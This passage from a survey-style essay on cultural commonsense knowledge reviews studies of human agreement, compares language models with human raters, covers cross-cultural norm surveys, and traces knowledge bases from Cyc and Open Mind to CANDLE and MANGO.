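Raters agreed most on plain factual statements about the physical world. *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu's (2024) slides for a university reading group, lists technology, natural science and geography among the highest-scoring domains, and philosophy, social science and religion among the lowest. Claims that online participants classed as facts, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, scored 9.4 points higher on average than those they classed as opinions, such as that you should never travel with anyone you don't love.

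People also misjudge how widely others share their beliefs, and the size of the error depends on the topic. CSSLab reports that raters overestimated how many people would agree with religious statements but were almost exactly right about technical ones. Knowledge bases built from what volunteers consider obvious can contain the same error. A volunteer is probably right that everyone knows how a hammer works, but may be generalising from their own circle when they assume the same about prayer.

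Claims that people wrote when asked directly also scored higher than claims from emails, news and aphorisms, which writers had used to persuade someone. Claims from these persuasive sources make up 38% of the collection and include statements such as "We should sign up for the mailing list", which is not the kind of thing people leave unsaid because the listener already knows it. The average over all 4,407 claims therefore probably understates how widely people share the kind of knowledge that ConceptNet and ATOMIC were meant to hold.

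Whiting told Magubane (2024) that age, education and political leaning had little effect on a person's score. Social perceptiveness, the ability to understand what other people are thinking, had a larger effect. But two groups with the same average score can still believe different things, because each may disagree with the majority on different claims.

### Why agreement shrinks as groups grow

Even when people agree about most claims taken one at a time, few of them may share the same set of beliefs. Whiting and Watts therefore added a collective measure called pq common sense. A population has it, for given values of p and q, if at least a fraction p of its members give the same answers to at least a fraction q of the claims. If nearly everyone agreed about nearly everything, both fractions could be close to 1.

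Calculating how much everyday knowledge people share requires everyone's answers to the same claims, but the survey collected only 102,300 ratings, about 1% of the roughly nine million possible. Whiting and Watts trained a statistical model to predict the rest from characteristics of the raters and claims. They then took 50 claims, ranging from the least to the most commonsensical, and looked for the largest groups of people who shared answers.

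By Liu's account, about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. Both estimates are probably too high, because the statistical model tended to overestimate agreement. Magubane quotes Whiting's conclusion that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support, because much of the fall comes from requiring people to agree on more claims at once. Suppose that 82% of people give the usual answer to each of 13 claims, about a quarter of the 50, and that their answers are independent. The share who give the usual answer to all 13 is 0.82¹³, or about 8%. For 25 claims it is 0.82²⁵, which is less than 1%. We would therefore expect a curve like the survey's even if people largely agreed about each individual claim.

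For a knowledge base, the share of people who accept a single claim is usually a more useful measure than the share who accept a whole set of claims. When a program looks up whether lemons are sour, only agreement on that claim matters. Agreement on a set matters when a task depends on several claims at once. If readers need five unstated facts to follow a story, and 95% of them know each one, only about 77% will know all five (0.95⁵, assuming independence).

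### Where the raters lived

Whiting and Watts recruited 2,141 people in September 2022 and kept 2,046 of them. All but ten of those recruited were from the United States. Three came from Canada, and one each came from Bangladesh, Romania, France, Mexico, Italy, Germany and Australia. About 80% of the final group were white, and 62% had at least a four-year college degree. Whiting and Watts asked raters about "most other people" without specifying which people, so most raters presumably had other Americans in mind.

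A survey of Americans can rule a claim out of the universal core, but it can't show that a claim belongs there. If Americans split evenly over a proverb, not everyone on earth accepts it. But a claim that every American accepts might still be local. "If you need the police, dial 911" would probably have scored close to 100%, though many other countries use a different number.

Disagreement among Americans also doesn't show that cultures disagree. Of 21 raters, 12 agreed with the claim "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Some may have taken the sentence literally and others as encouragement, or they may have had different experiences in their own careers. To measure culture's effect, researchers would have to put the same claims to people in many societies and compare the differences between societies with those inside each one. Magubane mentions a global study as the logical next step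 for the project.

Critics of a general commonsense store can therefore cite this survey as evidence against the idea that what is obvious to one person is obvious to everyone. The survey doesn't support labeling commonsense by country, because all this disagreement would remain under the label "United States".

### Language models and the same raters

Commonsense tests for language models usually have one correct answer per question, supplied by the test's designer. Tuan Dung Nguyen, Watts and Whiting object in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that a high score on such a test shows only that the model resembles the test's designer. They cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the labels.

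How serious this is depends on the question. If a share p of people would answer "true", two people picked at random give the same answer with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Two people chosen at random would agree 51% of the time on a claim that 57% accept, such as the one about showing up, so a second designer would be almost as likely to reverse the label as to confirm it. For a claim that 98% accept, they would agree 96% of the time. One designer's label is good enough for "A ball is round" but close to arbitrary for an aphorism. A simple remedy might be to ask twenty people about each question before releasing the test, and to drop or mark the questions on which they split.

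Nguyen, Watts and Whiting compared models with the 2,046 raters instead of using a designer's answers. They asked 35 language models the same two questions about every claim and scored each model as if it were one more participant. Twenty-five of the models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the raters, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Within a family, larger models usually scored higher, by an average of 8.6 points for a tenfold increase in size. But scores had no significant relationship with how much users liked the models on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

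Most of these models are old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but the rest, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2, came out between October 2022 and June 2024, so the results don't describe the leading models of late 2026. Each model also had to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and most had no chance to reason first. Because the majority opinion came from human raters, a model lost points for giving an unpopular answer about a political slogan just as it did for getting a fact wrong.

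A more recent study, cited by Eriksson and colleagues in their 2026 test of language models, found that models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants.

The second part of the comparison treats a model as a stand-in for a population. If a model answers "yes" with 70% probability, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting take this to mean that 70% of an imaginary population would agree. They then give each claim a commonsensicality score for that population. The claim about experience scored 60% for GPT-3.5's imaginary population and 83% for the human raters. Over all the claims, the best models' scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. When the researchers split the human raters into two random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.60.

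The figure of 0.60 isn't the highest correlation a model could reach. Each half had only about 12 raters per claim, so much of the mismatch between the halves is sampling noise. By a standard formula, the full set of ratings has a reliability of

2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75,

and a model that knew exactly how commonsensical each claim was would correlate with the ratings at about √0.75, or 0.87. The best models were therefore further from the limit than a comparison of 0.43 with 0.60 suggests.

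Some of this shortfall may come from the method. Training a model to be a helpful assistant tends to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1, so a model that answers "yes" 99% of the time may still have learned that only 60% of people would. Asking it what percentage of people would say "yes" would have been a better test of what it has learned about people.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The American survey could not be used to compare societies. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. They combined 15 behaviours, including talking, eating, crying, kissing, arguing and using a mobile phone, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a library, a job interview, a bus and a party, to make 150 scenarios. Participants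 rated a selection of these from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers coded as −2.5 to 2.5. On average, about 54 people in each society rated each scenario.

Societies ranked the scenarios by acceptability in much the same order, and ratings varied far more between scenarios than between societies. People also had similar reasons for disapproving. They generally thought that kissing in a job interview was vulgar, that laughing out loud in a library was inconsiderate and that reading a newspaper at the cinema made no sense. The researchers divided the societies into two halves by their moral values and measured how often people in each half raised a given objection to each scenario. The two sets of figures correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

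Societies differed mainly in how permissive they were overall. Eriksson and colleagues scored each society on "individualistic morality", or how far people put preventing harm and protecting freedom ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. One question, for example, was whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point went with ratings 0.28 higher on average. That implies a gap of about 0.9 points between the two countries, on a scale five points long. However, more individualistic societies were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, and less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour, than their general permissiveness would suggest.

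A similar order still leaves room for disagreement about particular cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worldwide average ratings of the 150 scenarios have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and that each society departs from those averages with a standard deviation of 0.4. The ratings of any two societies will then correlate at about

1.2² / (1.2² + 0.4²) = 0.9.

A behaviour whose worldwide average is zero would be slightly acceptable in half the societies and slightly unacceptable in the other half. A visitor is more likely to need advice about a behaviour that societies may disagree on, such as eating on a bus, than about one they may all agree on, such as laughing at a funeral.

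The researchers also compared their results with a survey from 2000 to 2003 that covered 12 of the behaviours in the same ten situations. In the 22 societies of the main comparison, ratings had changed little overall and kept nearly the same order, but the ratings of some behaviours had shifted in the same direction in almost every society.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where ratings rose |
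|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

The average change for crying, 0.56 points, is more than half the implied gap between Ethiopia and Sweden. A knowledge base that recorded norms in 2002, about when Open Mind's volunteers were entering their facts, might therefore need new entries as well as country labels.

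The survey could make societies look more alike than they are. It used convenience samples with an average age of 27, and over half the participants were students, who may be more similar across countries than older people are. Students and non-students had similar moral values, though, and the samples' values fairly closely matched those in nationally representative surveys. The survey also left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, because local ethics reviewers required it. Norms about these behaviours may be unusually strict there, so the omissions could hide differences between societies.

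The choice of scenarios matters even more. Eriksson and colleagues needed behaviours and situations that people would recognise everywhere, and asked local researchers to report any that were irrelevant in their society, so the 150 scenarios could not include customs that exist in only a few places. The survey is good evidence that people share norms about common situations, but it doesn't measure how much of social life consists of such situations.

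### A score for how local a statement is

Both surveys depend on people to rate every item, which would be expensive for millions of assertions. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose having a language model estimate how specific a statement is to one culture. The model gives each statement a number from 0 to 1 for how common it is in each of several countries. The researchers average three runs and compute

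CCI = p(target) − average of p(other countries).

The index runs from −1 to 1. If a model rates a New Year custom at 0.9 for Japan and 0.1 on average for the other countries, the custom's index for Japan is 0.8. If the model rates "lemons are sour" at 0.95 for every country, the index is 0.

To test the index, Ohashi and Iyatomi had GPT-5 write sentences about Japanese culture and about life in general, and kept 200 of each after checking them by hand. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a randomly chosen sentence about Japanese culture had a higher index than a randomly chosen general one 95.6% of the time. Asking the same model how specific each sentence was to Japan did slightly better, at 96.3%. The index did better than asking for three of the other four models, by up to 14 percentage points. However, a language model wrote the sentences, so they probably reflect what such models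 already treat as typically Japanese.

The index also depends on the countries compared. When Ohashi and Iyatomi compared Japan with Brazil, France and the United States, again using gpt-oss-20b, the median for the Japanese sentences was 0.82. Replacing Brazil and France with China and South Korea lowered it to 0.70, because Japan's neighbours share some of its customs. This dependence is useful because knowledge can be specific to Japan only relative to other countries.

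A value near zero can mean that something is common everywhere, such as "people sleep at night", or common nowhere, such as "people ride ostriches to work". Anyone looking for general commonsense would therefore have to check that the country ratings are high as well as equal.

Ohashi and Iyatomi also applied the index to two existing Japanese tests of commonsense, to estimate roughly how much of one country's commonsense is local. In the first, a set of 1,119 everyday questions, 52% had an index of 0.1 or less and 30% were above 0.5. In the second, a set of 3,992 judgements about whether an action is morally acceptable, the shares were 81% and 10%. By this measure, most of what the Japanese writers treated as commonsense wasn't particularly Japanese, and the moral judgements were more general than the everyday questions. Models also did worse on the local questions. Llama 3.1, for instance,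 correctly answered 90% of the most general everyday questions, compared with 82% of those with an index between 0.8 and 0.9.

The language model's estimates are the weak point. The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated differences between societies by more than half, and their estimates for a given scenario had an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the actual ratings. If models also underestimate differences in other everyday knowledge, the index will be too close to zero for many local customs, and the share of general items in the Japanese tests will be too high. A better model may not solve the problem, because those four models were larger and newer than any that Ohashi and Iyatomi used to calculate the index.

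The index may still be useful for deciding which assertions to check first. A builder could run it over ATOMIC, pick out the assertions with a high index for the United States, such as the one about dialling 911, and ask people in other countries about them. It would also be wise to ask about a random sample of low-index assertions, to find out how many local facts the model had missed.

### Physical facts, social norms, rituals and food

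Knowledge base builders can safely leave most basic physical facts unlabeled. Americans agree more about these facts than about social matters, and nearly all the physical questions in *Global PIQA* remained valid across languages. No survey has established how many such facts there are. Plain wording doesn't reliably identify them, because "milk is in the refrigerator" sounds as physical as "ice is cold", but whether it is true depends on how people in a place sell and store milk.

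Evidence from 90 societies supports a knowledge base that stores some social norms as general and others as specific to a society. The general part could hold extreme cases, such as the norm against kissing in a job interview, along with the usual reasons for objecting. Norms near the middle of the appropriateness scale need to be labelled with a society and a date. Adjusting only for how strict each society is would capture part of the variation but get some behaviours wrong, because the societies most relaxed about vulgarity are less relaxed about inconsiderate behaviour.

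Knowledge of rituals and food is the least likely to be shared beyond a basic outline, and these surveys are least informative about it. Eriksson and colleagues included funerals among their ten situations and eating among their 15 behaviours, so they can tell whether people in a society approve of eating at a funeral. They didn't ask what mourners eat, who cooks it or how many days the rites last. Such details can differ even within one country, as Madhusudan and colleagues found for festivals in India. Table manners can also differ between neighbouring cultures that share a basic food. Ohashi and Iyatomi's test sentences include picking up a small bowl and bringing it to your mouth, which is ordinary in Japan but which they note may be taboo in neighbouring cultures. Builders should therefore assume that a statement about a ritual or a meal is local until people from several places have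 confirmed it.

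## Earlier systems that recorded whose commonsense a fact was

A knowledge base builder who decides that a statement about a meal or a ritual is true only in some places needs a way to record where it holds. Cyc's designers had described a way to do this by 1998, long before Acharya and colleagues' survey. By 2006, researchers were comparing commonsense entered by volunteers in Brazil, Mexico and the United States.

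### How Cyc kept contradictory facts apart

Cyc kept everything in one flat collection for its first five years. Lenat reports that each new fact became harder to fit in as the collection grew. In 1989, when it passed 100,000 rules, the staff had to divide it into contexts, of which there were hundreds at first and thousands by 1998.

One difficulty with a flat collection is that everyday knowledge isn't consistent. "Pigs can talk" is true in *Animal Farm* and false on a real farm. To store both facts together, somebody has to write the condition into every rule about the novel. Contexts let Cyc's staff state a condition once for a whole group of assertions. Cyc uses (ist C P) to mean that assertion P is true in context C. P can be true in one context and false in another, and a program that reasons inside one context never encounters the contradiction. It also has far fewer assertions to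 search.

Contexts form a network from general to specialised. By default, a specialised context inherits everything in the general ones above it, so Cyc's assertions about sporting events also apply to baseball games. If an assertion in the specialised context contradicts an inherited one, it overrides the inherited one.

Moving an assertion in any other direction takes more work, because it may depend on assumptions that aren't part of the new context. Lenat calls this "lifting". In his example, everyone in a context about infantry combat is a male soldier by default, and the context contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". In a context about people in general, the rule has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". The program has to work out which assumptions the rule relied on and add them to it.

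### Culture as one of twelve dimensions

By 1998 Lenat thought contexts needed more structure than a name and a list of assumptions. He proposed describing each one by its position on twelve dimensions, including time, place, topic, level of detail and culture. Cyc's staff set the culture dimension with a predicate called mtAgentType ("mt" stands for microtheory). The statement (mtAgentType C K) means that people mentioned in context C belong to culture K unless something indicates otherwise.

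A relation called subCulture links cultures to their subcultures. Most aspects of a code of conduct pass from a culture to its subcultures, so a rule of politeness entered for Americans would normally apply to midwesterners too. But the cultures don't form a neat tree, because everyone belongs to several. Lenat lists twelve kinds, including religious, regional, generational, political and occupational cultures, and also mentions cultures of hackers, fishing and quilting.

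If a context has several mtAgentType statements, its people belong to all of those cultures at once, as in PoorWhiteSouthernBaptistCulture, one of the combinations Lenat names. The function cultureUnion is for contexts that bring different people together. In a context about American soldiers in Vietnam, for example, both American and Vietnamese culture matter, but hardly anyone belongs to both. This scheme made nationality one layer among many long before AlKhamissi and colleagues called for doing so, although each context still gives one default for everyone in it.

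Lenat doesn't discuss weddings, but the different lengths of American and Indian weddings fit his scheme well. The contexts in this table are invented.

| Context | Culture | Its own assertions | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | any | two people marry; guests attend | nothing about weddings |
| American weddings | American | the wedding lasts a few hours | two people marry; guests attend |
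| Indian weddings | Indian | the wedding lasts several days | two people marry; guests attend |
| Indian register-office weddings | Indian | the wedding lasts under an hour | two people marry; guests attend |

The two national contexts give different lengths for a wedding but share the general facts, which the staff enter only once. The register-office context has its own assertion about length, which overrides the "several days" it would otherwise inherit from Indian weddings.

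The general context deliberately leaves out how long a wedding lasts. If it contained "a few hours", every country that nobody had yet described would inherit the American answer. Lenat thought a question asked without a context should ideally get a set of answers, each paired with the context in which it is true. Asked how long a wedding lasts, Cyc would reply "a few hours" for American weddings and "several days" for Indian ones.

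A couple who belong to both cultures are harder to handle, because a context for their wedding could inherit from both national contexts and would then contain two incompatible defaults. Lenat includes another dimension for rules that settle such clashes, for example by preferring an expert's argument to a novice's, but somebody would still have to decide which rule suits weddings.

The predicate mtAgentType records whose behaviour a statement describes, which is not the same as who takes the statement for granted. Cyc has separate predicates for other senses of "whose":

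- mtAccessConstraint states who knows the contents of a context, or could learn them.
- believesMt states who believes them.
- mtSource states where they came from.

The first of these separates knowing something in theory from having absorbed it, much like the difference between a fact about a group and a default assumption. A label such as "India" on an assertion doesn't show which of these relations it means.

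### What the contexts cost

Lifting took so much computation that Cyc's staff allowed only trivial cases of it. This left little reason to write out a context's assumptions, so hardly anyone did.

The restriction also made Cyc miss conclusions. Suppose one context contains the rule that guests at an event lasting several days need somewhere to sleep, and another contains the fact that Indian weddings last several days. A program answering a wedding guest's question in a third context can't conclude that the guest needs somewhere to sleep unless it can import both the rule and the fact.

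Lenat says that choosing a context for a new assertion could take longer than thinking of the assertion. Larger contexts make the choice easier but mix in irrelevant material, while smaller ones require more lifting. His rule of thumb was that a collection of n assertions should have about √n contexts with √n assertions in each, so a million assertions would need about a thousand contexts of a thousand assertions each.

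The twelve dimensions were meant to reduce both burdens. They divide knowledge much more finely, since even ten settings on each would define a trillion possible contexts. But Lenat expected people to name very few of these. Someone entering a fact would usually copy the settings of a similar fact and adjust one or two. Cyc could infer other settings from the words, since an assertion that mentions a car can't be about a time before cars existed.

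Lenat was describing what he expected from this design, and he reports no measurements of the time it saved. Cyc had a place to record culture, but according to *GlobalMind* (Chung, 2006), a master's thesis at MIT, its builders had collected knowledge with little thought to cultural differences and had not yet used contexts to make Cyc's reasoning depend on culture.

### Open Mind in Brazil, Mexico and the United States

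Open Mind's definition of commonsense led its researchers to consider culture. Caseli, Sugiyama and Anacleto (2010), in *Using Common Sense to generate culturally contextualized Machine Translation*, report that the American and Brazilian projects both defined it as knowledge shared by a group of people "in a given time, space and culture". In their slang example, calling someone a chicken in English means calling them a coward, but the Portuguese word for chicken, *galinha*, can mean a man with many girlfriends.

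The Brazilian project, which started in August 2005, also recorded whose knowledge it was collecting. Contributors had to register, and the system stored each sentence with its author's gender, age group, education, city and state (Anacleto and Carvalho, *Improving Human-Computer Interaction by Developing Culture-sensitive Applications based on Common Sense Knowledge*). A program could then request a network built only from certain people's sentences, such as those of 13- to 29-year-olds in two states whose highest qualification was from high school. Each assertion in the network was listed with the number of sentences behind it and their IDs, so a program could look up the original wording.

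Reviewers removed misspelled sentences but were not allowed to reject one for being false. Anacleto and Carvalho argue that if most people in a community say "avocado is red", then it is commonsense for that community, whatever a specialist thinks. This applies Lenat's test of agreement to a single group. Accepting false sentences also lets in nonsense, such as one contributor's answer in their illustration, "You usually find a screw in a chair". The counts let users tell a common belief from one person's odd reply.

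After two and a half years the project had more than 174,000 sentences and 1,499 registered contributors. About 81% of the contributors were men, 67% were aged 18 to 29, and 73% lived in the south-east of Brazil. They were no more representative than the volunteers for other collections, but here anyone could see the imbalance and allow for it. That didn't help much with the smallest groups, since only 0.28% of contributors were over 65 and a network for older Brazilians would have drawn on about four people.

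Anacleto, Lieberman and colleagues, in *Can Common Sense uncover cultural differences in computer applications?* (2006), compared the Brazilian collection with Mexican and American ones. They chose food as the topic because it came up often in the Brazilian sentences, and picked out the most frequent answers in each collection. The next table gives some of these answers.

| | United States | Brazil | Mexico |
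|---|---|---|---|
| When people have lunch | noon to 2 pm | 11.30 am to 1 pm | 2 pm to 4 pm |
| When people have dinner | 6 pm to 7 pm | 6.30 pm to 8 pm | 8 pm to 9 pm |
| Breakfast foods | bagels, pancakes | bread | eggs with hot sauce, tamales |
| Lunch foods | pizza, sandwiches, hamburgers, hot dogs | meat, egg, salad, rice, beans | tacos, roast meat, chicken with mole |
| Dinner foods | baked chicken, clam chowder, steak and eggs | soup, salad, sandwiches, rice and beans | coffee and cookies, quesadillas, tamales |

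Anacleto and colleagues don't say how many people gave each answer, and they don't claim to have described a national culture. They wanted plausible answers rather than accurate ones. The clam chowder may mean that some of the American answers came from New England, where the dish is a speciality and where MIT ran the project. But a reader can tell from the table whether somebody in Mexico will be hungry at noon, which the unlabelled assertion "people eat lunch at noon" doesn't show.

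### An email assistant that compared dinners

Anacleto and colleagues used these collections in a trial email program that watched what the user typed and pointed out possible misunderstandings. If someone wrote "I am going to have a dinner next Friday in my place", it went through eight steps:

1. It picked out the important words, such as "dinner".
2. It looked these up in the main Open Mind network to find related ideas, such as lunch, food and salad.
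3. It fetched what the national networks contained about all of them.
4. It measured how similar the assertions from different countries were.
5. It searched for analogies between the countries.
6. It ranked the results by relevance and similarity.
7. It chose the highest-ranked results, taking analogies first.
8. It turned them into English sentences.

In the fifth step, the program looks for two assertions that have the same relation and one phrase in common, and treats the phrases that differ as counterparts. For example, the American network contained (dinner, KindOf, heavy meal), and the Mexican one contained (dinner, KindOf, light meal). If the Mexican network also had (lunch, KindOf, heavy meal), the program would match an American dinner to a Mexican lunch. It displayed a result of this type on its screen, "Dinner is for Brazilians what lunch is for Mexicans".

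The program also had to avoid silly analogies. Mexican contributors had said that dinner is coffee and cookies, and American contributors had said that dinner is baked chicken. The two statements differ in only one phrase, but coffee and cookies are not the Mexican equivalent of baked chicken. The program therefore allowed analogies only for certain relations and listed the other facts separately.

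The program could show people customs they might not think to ask about, so it was an early answer to the problem of the man in Ohio invited to Chennai. MIT Media Lab's *Finding Cultural Differences in Text* describes similar software for party invitations, which would suggest that Americans might expect hip-hop dancing and Mexicans salsa. Both examples could easily become stereotypes, since many Mexican parties have no salsa. Anacleto and colleagues had not run formal tests with users. They say the suggestions were not very accurate, but that users liked the occasional useful one and didn't find the rest too distracting.

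The second step used the main Open Mind network as a neutral standard, though Anacleto and colleagues admitted that this network was culturally biased too. Once there were enough collections in other languages, they wanted to make a "worldwide" knowledge base by removing all culture-specific statements. They proposed to do this by comparing collections instead of asking annotators what is universal. The result would be almost exactly the general store that a strict definition of commonsense requires.

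They don't explain how a program would recognise a culture-specific statement. A fact may be missing from the Mexican collection because Mexicans disagree with it or because nobody typed it in. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three collections has a 30% chance of containing any particular universal fact. Only 2.7% of universal facts (0.3³) would appear in all three, so a program that kept only shared statements would discard nearly all the universal facts. If it removed only statements that another collection contradicts, it would keep every local custom that the other contributors hadn't mentioned.

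### GlobalMind

Chung's GlobalMind ran into this difficulty. It had a separate network for each combination of language and country, and bilingual volunteers linked assertions that meant the same thing. One of its programs looked for counterparts, such as Korean spoons and chopsticks for American forks and knives. Another looked for differences between two countries on a given subject by deleting the assertions their networks shared and reporting the rest. It was meant, for example, to warn a Korean visitor about tipping in American restaurants. Chung reports that it returned many "differences" that were equally true in Korea, because the Korean network was too small to contain them.

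Seven Korean participants judged the first choices of the program for finding counterparts on 61 common English words, and rated 86% of them the same as the original in meaning or similar. But most of the words were like "tree" and "mother", and a dictionary gave the same translation as the program for 49 of them. For the other 12, participants rated only 29% of the choices the same or similar. The test therefore shows that the program could translate common words, but offers much less evidence that it could match customs.

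GlobalMind's records also show why recording a sentence's language is a poor substitute for recording its contributor's culture. By June 2006 its website had 32,254 new sentences. Of these, 7,787 were in English and only 1,360 came from people with an American background, so they wrote at most about 17% of the English sentences. People with a German background contributed 1,657 sentences, although the site didn't offer German.

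Chung also reused the older Open Mind sentences, which had no information about culture. Most of the sentences in the network labelled "English/America" therefore probably came from people whose nationality nobody had recorded.

### Why later resources left this out

Part of the explanation is that, according to Anacleto and Carvalho, the American Open Mind project didn't record its volunteers' profiles. Liu and Singh built ConceptNet automatically from that project's sentences, and no extraction rule could recover where the writers lived.

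This doesn't explain why later versions of ConceptNet, which drew on Open Mind's sister projects, still had no field for a contributor's background. An example on ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph* page gives an assertion's language, original sentence and weight, but no country or age group. The builders of these resources don't explain the omission, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they did.

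One likely reason is that researchers came to use language as a proxy for culture. MIT Media Lab's *Multilingual Common Sense* describes collections in Portuguese and Korean and proposes to let knowledge bases in different languages "learn from each other". Caseli and colleagues were likewise working on filling gaps in one country's network with relations from the other's. Copying is safe for "books are for learning", which appears in both, but copying the hour of lunch would erase differences that the separate collections had preserved. The language labels could also be coarse. ConceptNet stored Indonesian and Malay under one code until version 5.8 in 2020.

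The purpose of the collections had probably changed as well. ConceptNet's maintainers redesigned version 5.5 to work better with word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers. Training embeddings or a model such as COMET takes a lot of data in one simple format. Dividing the data by group makes each part smaller, as GlobalMind and the four older Brazilians show. Any benefit appears only if somebody tests the result on people from different groups. Builders who tested on standard English questions had little reason to accept the drawbacks of Lenat's approach.

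ATOMIC collected new data from paid annotators, so it could have recorded each annotator's nationality. It may have left nationality out because it followed the triple format of earlier resources, which had no slot for it.

ConceptNet later had a related problem with offensive words. A dictionary can explain that a term is a slur, but ConceptNet took only the link between the slur and an ordinary word, and its links "appear with no context". In version 5.8, its maintainers used Wiktionary's warning labels to leave out many such entries and removed others by hand. Removing slurs does no harm to a commonsense collection, but the same treatment would work badly for a custom that has lost its label, because deleting "lunch is at two in the afternoon" also removes something that many Mexicans take for granted.

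## Collecting cultural commonsense at scale

Collecting culturally labelled knowledge by hand is slow. GlobalMind gathered about 32,000 new sentences from volunteers, and Nguyen and colleagues counted just 225 assertions in the 2020 survey of rituals in the United States and India. Researchers have since built much larger collections with software that extracts customs from web pages, social media and encyclopedias or prompts a language model to write them.

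### Extracting customs from web pages

CANDLE, which Nguyen and colleagues built in 2023, starts from 365 million English web pages and a list of 272 places, 14 religions and 100 occupations. It has six steps:

1. Find every sentence that mentions one of these groups, including under other names such as "the States".
2. Keep only general claims. "Germans like their currywurst" passes, but "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" doesn't.
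3. Sort the sentences by topic, such as food, clothing or rituals.
4. Cluster sentences that mean the same thing, and have GPT-3 write one sentence to represent each cluster.
5. Pick out each cluster's main concepts, such as miso soup, from phrases that occur in more than 60% of its sentences.
6. Rank the clusters and discard the worst.

The third step uses a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence counts as being about food if it probably implies "This text is about food" and probably doesn't imply that the text is about politics or business.

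This process discards almost all of the text. For food in 196 countries, CANDLE began with 8 billion sentences and found 300 million that mentioned a country. Only 13 million of those made general claims, and 769,000 of these were about food. They formed 42,000 clusters, of which fewer than 9,000 passed the last step. The whole collection has 1.1 million sentences in about 60,000 clusters. It includes the claims that South Asian brides often wear henna and that firefighters use ladders to reach fires, though the second is something almost everyone knows about firefighters, not one of their customs.

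The ranking averages four scores: how often a claim occurs, how specific it is, how well it fits its topic and how distinctive it is. Distinctiveness is

log(N / n),

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. N is the number of sentences on the topic for all groups of the same kind, and n is the number in clusters with a similar meaning once the groups' names are hidden. If 20,000 out of 100,000 sentences about countries' drinks resemble "people drink tea", N/n is 5. For a claim that only 100 sentences resemble, it is 1,000. CANDLE therefore favours customs that set a country apart, which suits a quiz or a travel guide. But much of what people in a country take for granted is also normal next door, and that knowledge ranks low.

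Mechanical Turk workers rated CANDLE's plausibility at 1.50 out of 2 for five well-known countries, compared with 1.32 for the 2020 survey. In a separate test covering 196 countries, CANDLE scored 1.25, about the same as sentences that GPT-3 wrote from memory. This suggests that CANDLE is less reliable for less famous countries, although the workers may also have been worse at judging statements about those countries.

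Nguyen and colleagues then gave GPT-3 500 multiple-choice questions from online culture quizzes. It answered 77.0% correctly on its own and 81.4% when each question came with two relevant CANDLE sentences. The sentences helped most with traditions (from 72.4% to 79.6%) and hardly at all with food and drink, where GPT-3 already scored 92%. Quiz writers probably favor striking customs, as CANDLE's ranking does, so this test may overstate how useful CANDLE is.

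### Adding customs to COMET

CANDLE's sentences describe groups, whereas COMET predicts what a person in a given situation will do or feel. Bhatia and Shwartz combined the two in GD-COMET by training the language model BART on 770,000 of CANDLE's higher-scoring sentences, and then on ATOMIC 2020. The first stage supplied customs. The second taught the model to write inferences but also brought in all of ATOMIC's unlabelled assertions, so GD-COMET keeps the old defaults alongside the cultural knowledge.

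Two graduate students from each of five countries graded inferences from COMET and GD-COMET on a scale of 0 to 3. GD-COMET had the higher average for cultural relevance in all five countries. The average rose from 2.32 to 2.62 for India and from 1.93 to 2.13 for South Korea, though South Korea's score for avoiding stereotypes rose only from 1.86 to 1.92. COMET's relevance scores for the other countries were 1.97 for Nigeria, 2.09 for Iran and 2.28 for Indonesia. The test used only 20 sentences per country, all built from templates.

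In the test with film images, GD-COMET's inferences helped more than COMET's. They improved accuracy most on African images, from 58.2% with no added knowledge to 64.8%. Most of these images came from East Africa. Accuracy on East Asian images rose from 47.9% to 53.1%, but people scored 83%. Bhatia and Shwartz supplied the country of each film, so the test doesn't show that GD-COMET can recognise a culture by itself.

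Leaving out the second stage, and so using inferences from a model trained on CANDLE's sentences but not on ATOMIC, lowered accuracy to 52.7%, below the 58.6% achieved with no added knowledge. For this task, at least, training on sentences about customs helped only when the model was also trained to draw inferences about situations.

### Asking a language model

For MANGO, published in 2024, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the assertions. Asking about every concept in every culture would have cost too much and produced nonsense, so they either named a concept and let GPT-3.5 choose the cultures, or named a culture and let it choose the concepts. Given "chopsticks", it wrote that they are standard in Japan and exotic in Western countries. Given "Japan", it wrote that tipping is uncommon there but expected in the United States.

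Nguyen and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with about 20,000 concepts from ConceptNet and CANDLE, and separately with 286 places and religions. GPT-3.5 named new cultures in response to the concepts and new concepts in response to the cultures, and they used these as prompts in a second round. They then removed assertions with vague labels such as "other cultures" and merged the remaining half a million or so into 167,396.

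All this took under five hours and cost $112, or about 0.07 cents per merged assertion, compared with six cents for a human-written triple in West and colleagues' work.

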